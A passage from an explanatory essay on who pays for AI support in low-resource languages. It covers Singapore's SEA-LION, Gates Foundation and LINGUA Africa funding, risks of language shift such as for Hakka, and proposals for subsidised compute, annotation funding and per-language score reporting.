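Anthropic acknowledged the market's limits in May 2026, when it announced a four-year, $200 million programme with the Gates Foundation for areas "where markets alone will not" extend the benefits of AI, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Forms $200 Million Partnership With the Gates Foundation*. The total includes grants, technical support and Claude credits, and covers health, education and other fields besides language. The partners intend to release the African-language data they pay for so that Anthropic's competitors benefit too, according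 to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million*.

### Who could pay instead

Each possible payer wants something different in return, and each could stop for different reasons.

| Payer | What it gains | What it can demand | What happens if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Customers and a better product | Exclusive use of the data | The next model may be worse in the language |
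| Government | Services that reach more citizens | Open licences, local jobs, a say in how services work | Projects end with the budget |
| Foundation | Progress on goals such as health | Open licences and published results | Few others can replace a large donor |
| Language community | Tools that fit its needs | Consent, limits on use, a share of income | Organisers leave and take local knowledge with them |
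| Users | A service they can use now | Little, except by switching products | The poorest lose access first |

Governments usually pay for public goods, and Singapore has one of the better-documented programmes. In December 2023 it announced S$70 million (about US$52 million) for language models suited to Southeast Asia. The best-known result is SEA-LION, a family of models that anyone can download. Its developer, the national programme AI Singapore, has signed the pledge. AI Singapore trained the first versions from scratch, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and later switched to adapting open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba.

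Two Indonesian companies, GoTo and Indosat, built their own Indonesian model on a SEA-LION model. Singapore's taxpayers therefore helped pay for AI in the main language of a much larger neighbour, a spillover typical of public goods. The S$70 million also covers work other than SEA-LION. The switch to adapting existing models suggests that even a rich government saw little point in repeating training that large companies had already paid for. SEA-LION now depends on those companies continuing to release open models.

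Countries with less money often rely on foreign aid, which can end for reasons unrelated to the project. Germany's FAIR Forward programme ran from 2019 to 2026, according to the *FAIR Forward Impact Report and Replication Kit* (2026) from GIZ, the German development agency. GIZ helped create open voice data in Kinyarwanda, Swahili and Luganda. The recordings remain available after the programme ends, but someone else will have to pay to extend them or keep any services running.

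Separately, the Gates Foundation and donors from Germany, Britain and Canada committed $10 million to including African languages in AI models (Devex's *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models*). Such funding is becoming scarcer. Pollard (2026) reports in *Bill Gates pushes for 'smart use' of AI* that 26 of the 34 wealthiest countries cut development aid last year. A health ministry that has lost aid for medicines is unlikely to make up a shortfall in language data.

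African governments have begun to organise their own efforts. In July 2026, Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo backed ATLAS Umoja AI (unrelated to the ATLAS experiments), which aims to pool datasets and expertise, according to tech.africa's *Five African governments back African-language AI push* (2026). Pooling makes economic sense because many languages cross borders. Several countries can share the cost of Hausa or Swahili data, and none loses anything when others use it.

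Mobile phone companies may be the most promising commercial payers. In October 2025, MTN, Orange, Vodacom and other operators joined African AI groups to develop language models (GSMA, 2025). An operator in Nigeria earns money whenever a customer uses mobile data to reach a model, whichever company made it. It can therefore profit from open Hausa language data even if its rivals use it too, but it has little reason to pay for a language with few customers.

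Foundations can attach conditions to funding that companies would seldom choose themselves. Microsoft, the Gates Foundation, Google's charitable arm and Masakhane run LINGUA Africa, which funds data, models and applications. Every project must contribute openly licensed resources (Vota, 2026, *Apply Now*). Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists the 26 chosen projects, which cover more than 50 languages and dialects. Some serve languages that no company would choose on commercial grounds, such as Tjwao in Zimbabwe and Tanzanian Sign Language. Even if every project had received the largest available grant, the total would be only $6.5 million in cash.

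Communities have less money than the others but control recordings the others need. Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty* calls for global data rules that put communities at the centre. Mozilla Data Collective, another signatory, runs a platform where communities can share datasets on their own terms. Communities can demand more when their recordings are harder to replace.

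### What it costs to do nothing

Poor language support can cause harm even when a service appears to work. The Gates Foundation gives the example of a pregnant woman in Malawi who says her water has broken. A model that translates her words literally would produce "thrown away water", and a health worker reading that might not realise she is in labour.

Safety measures can also be weaker outside English. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025), a Cohere policy paper that Hooker co-wrote, cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 gave harmful or irrelevant answers more often in lower-resource languages. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the size of the problem may have changed. But if companies test safety mainly in English, they may not notice if it persists.

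People who speak some English can use a model in English, but they may learn less from it than they would in their own language. Roy and Roy describe an experiment with 294 university students, in which those taught in a foreign language without language support learned less of both the subject and the foreign language than those taught in their own. A chatbot that can explain a programming error only in English would probably put Bengali speakers at a similar disadvantage.

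The greatest long-term risk is that people gradually stop using their own language when they use AI. Chang (2026), in *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, considers this risk for Hakka, a Chinese minority language in Taiwan. Chang proposes that people who can and want to use a minority language will switch to a dominant one more often if AI works worse in their own. Chang expects this to hold after accounting for how well they speak each language, what the task requires and which language they already preferred.

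If this is right, the gap could reinforce itself. People who switch to Mandarin write less Hakka, which leaves less new Hakka text for training the next models. Peppin and colleagues describe another such cycle. Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data and use other models to grade the results, and both methods work best in languages that models already handle well.

Chang's paper is conceptual and presents the switching effect as a hypothesis. It offers no experimental evidence that AI has caused anyone to give up Hakka, which was in decline long before chatbots. Families, schools and employers probably matter much more. Researchers could test the idea by randomly giving bilingual volunteers either a good or a poor Hakka model, then recording which language they choose a month later.

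Closing the gap could also reduce variety within languages. Chang cites a study of more than 880,000 texts, which found that AI rewriting kept the meaning but reduced the variety of writing styles. A model that writes only one standard form of Hakka could make the language more useful while discouraging the use of its dialects. Chang therefore recommends checking whether a system preserves this variety and giving communities the authority to correct the system.

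Better models also won't help people who can't access them. Only 36.5% of people in rural Bangladesh use the internet, compared with 71.4% in cities, according to survey figures that Roy and Roy cite. The pledge's signatories recognise that electricity, internet connections and cheap devices are necessary, but none of the four work areas covers them. Models small enough to run offline on a phone would help with part of this problem.

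### What Stanford and Cohere propose

Stanford HAI recommends subsidising computing, funding research that produces more and better language data, and letting communities co-own the results. Peppin and colleagues recommend similar subsidies, long-term funding for annotation, and public reporting of how well models perform in each language. Cohere sells multilingual models and would benefit from more such data and research, though so would its competitors.

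Subsidised compute is the easiest of these to provide. Britain is funding a computing cluster for public-sector AI at the University of Cape Town, according to Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity*. Cloud companies can offer credits for their own services, which cost them less than the same amount in cash. LINGUA Africa's largest grants include up to $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in compute credits.

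But compute is seldom the main expense in adapting a model to one language. LINGUA Africa's smallest grants offer up to $50,000 in credits, enough for more than 16,000 hours on one H100 chip at $3 an hour. Microsoft's final training run for its 12-billion-parameter Chichewa model took about 155 such hours. Credits can also pay for machine translation, failed experiments and hosting. Peppin and colleagues report that researchers in Africa and Southeast Asia struggle to afford even to test existing models. Still, most projects would probably get further with fewer credits and more cash to pay speakers and transcribers.

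Funding for annotation addresses the shortage more directly. Peppin and colleagues want it to last for years, particularly for endangered languages. A one-off grant pays for a dataset, but the people who learned how to make it leave when the money runs out. Long-term funding would let a team correct mistakes, add dialects and write new test questions when models have learned the old ones. The case is strongest for languages like B in the example, where the data has value but no company can recover its cost.

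Reporting scores by language is much cheaper. Running the larger models on PluraMath cost less than $1,000, which any AI company could afford. Good test questions cost more, but every company can use the same ones. Published scores would let a clinic compare models before buying and would give companies a reason to improve their models in the weakest languages. The pledge's secretariat could also track the scores.

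This proposal has already had some success. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes voluntary commitments that AI companies adopted at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, which include testing their models in multiple languages. A company could meet that commitment by publishing an average score that hides the languages its models handle worst. A useful report would list every language separately, cover both writing and speech, and give the English score so that readers can work out the gap. An independent body should also keep some test questions secret, because the public ones may be in the models' training data.

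### Whether better models will make the spending unnecessary

Some of this money could be wasted if the next generation of models closes the gap anyway. Claude's Yoruba scores rose almost to the English level in about two years without any foundation having to buy compute for that. A government that spent heavily on its own Yoruba model in 2024 would probably now get better answers from a commercial one.

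Language B gives a rough idea of when waiting makes sense. The data costs $1 million and produces benefits of $700,000 a year, counting both the users' gains and the company's profit, so it pays for itself in about 17 months. The funder should wait if a new model would do the job just as well without that data within a year, but not if it would take three years, because waiting would then cost more than it saved. Nobody can predict the wait precisely for a particular language, but several years seems more likely for spoken Tjwao than for written Yoruba.

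Suzman defended the pledge after several AI companies had called for slower development of advanced models. "Even if AI was frozen right now", he said, the foundation would want to build these datasets and use them with today's tools. That is a good reason to continue if progress slows, but it doesn't answer the objection that rapid progress might make some datasets unnecessary.

Progress at the largest companies depends partly on such datasets. Meta trained its speech recognisers partly on African Next Voices recordings, and developers will probably train future models on whatever the coalition releases. If every funder waited for better models, there would be less data to train them on.

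The objection is much stronger against paying for adapted models, which soon fall behind, than against paying for recordings, translated sentences and test questions, which developers can reuse. Recordings of elderly speakers are the most urgent, because they can't be made after the speakers die.
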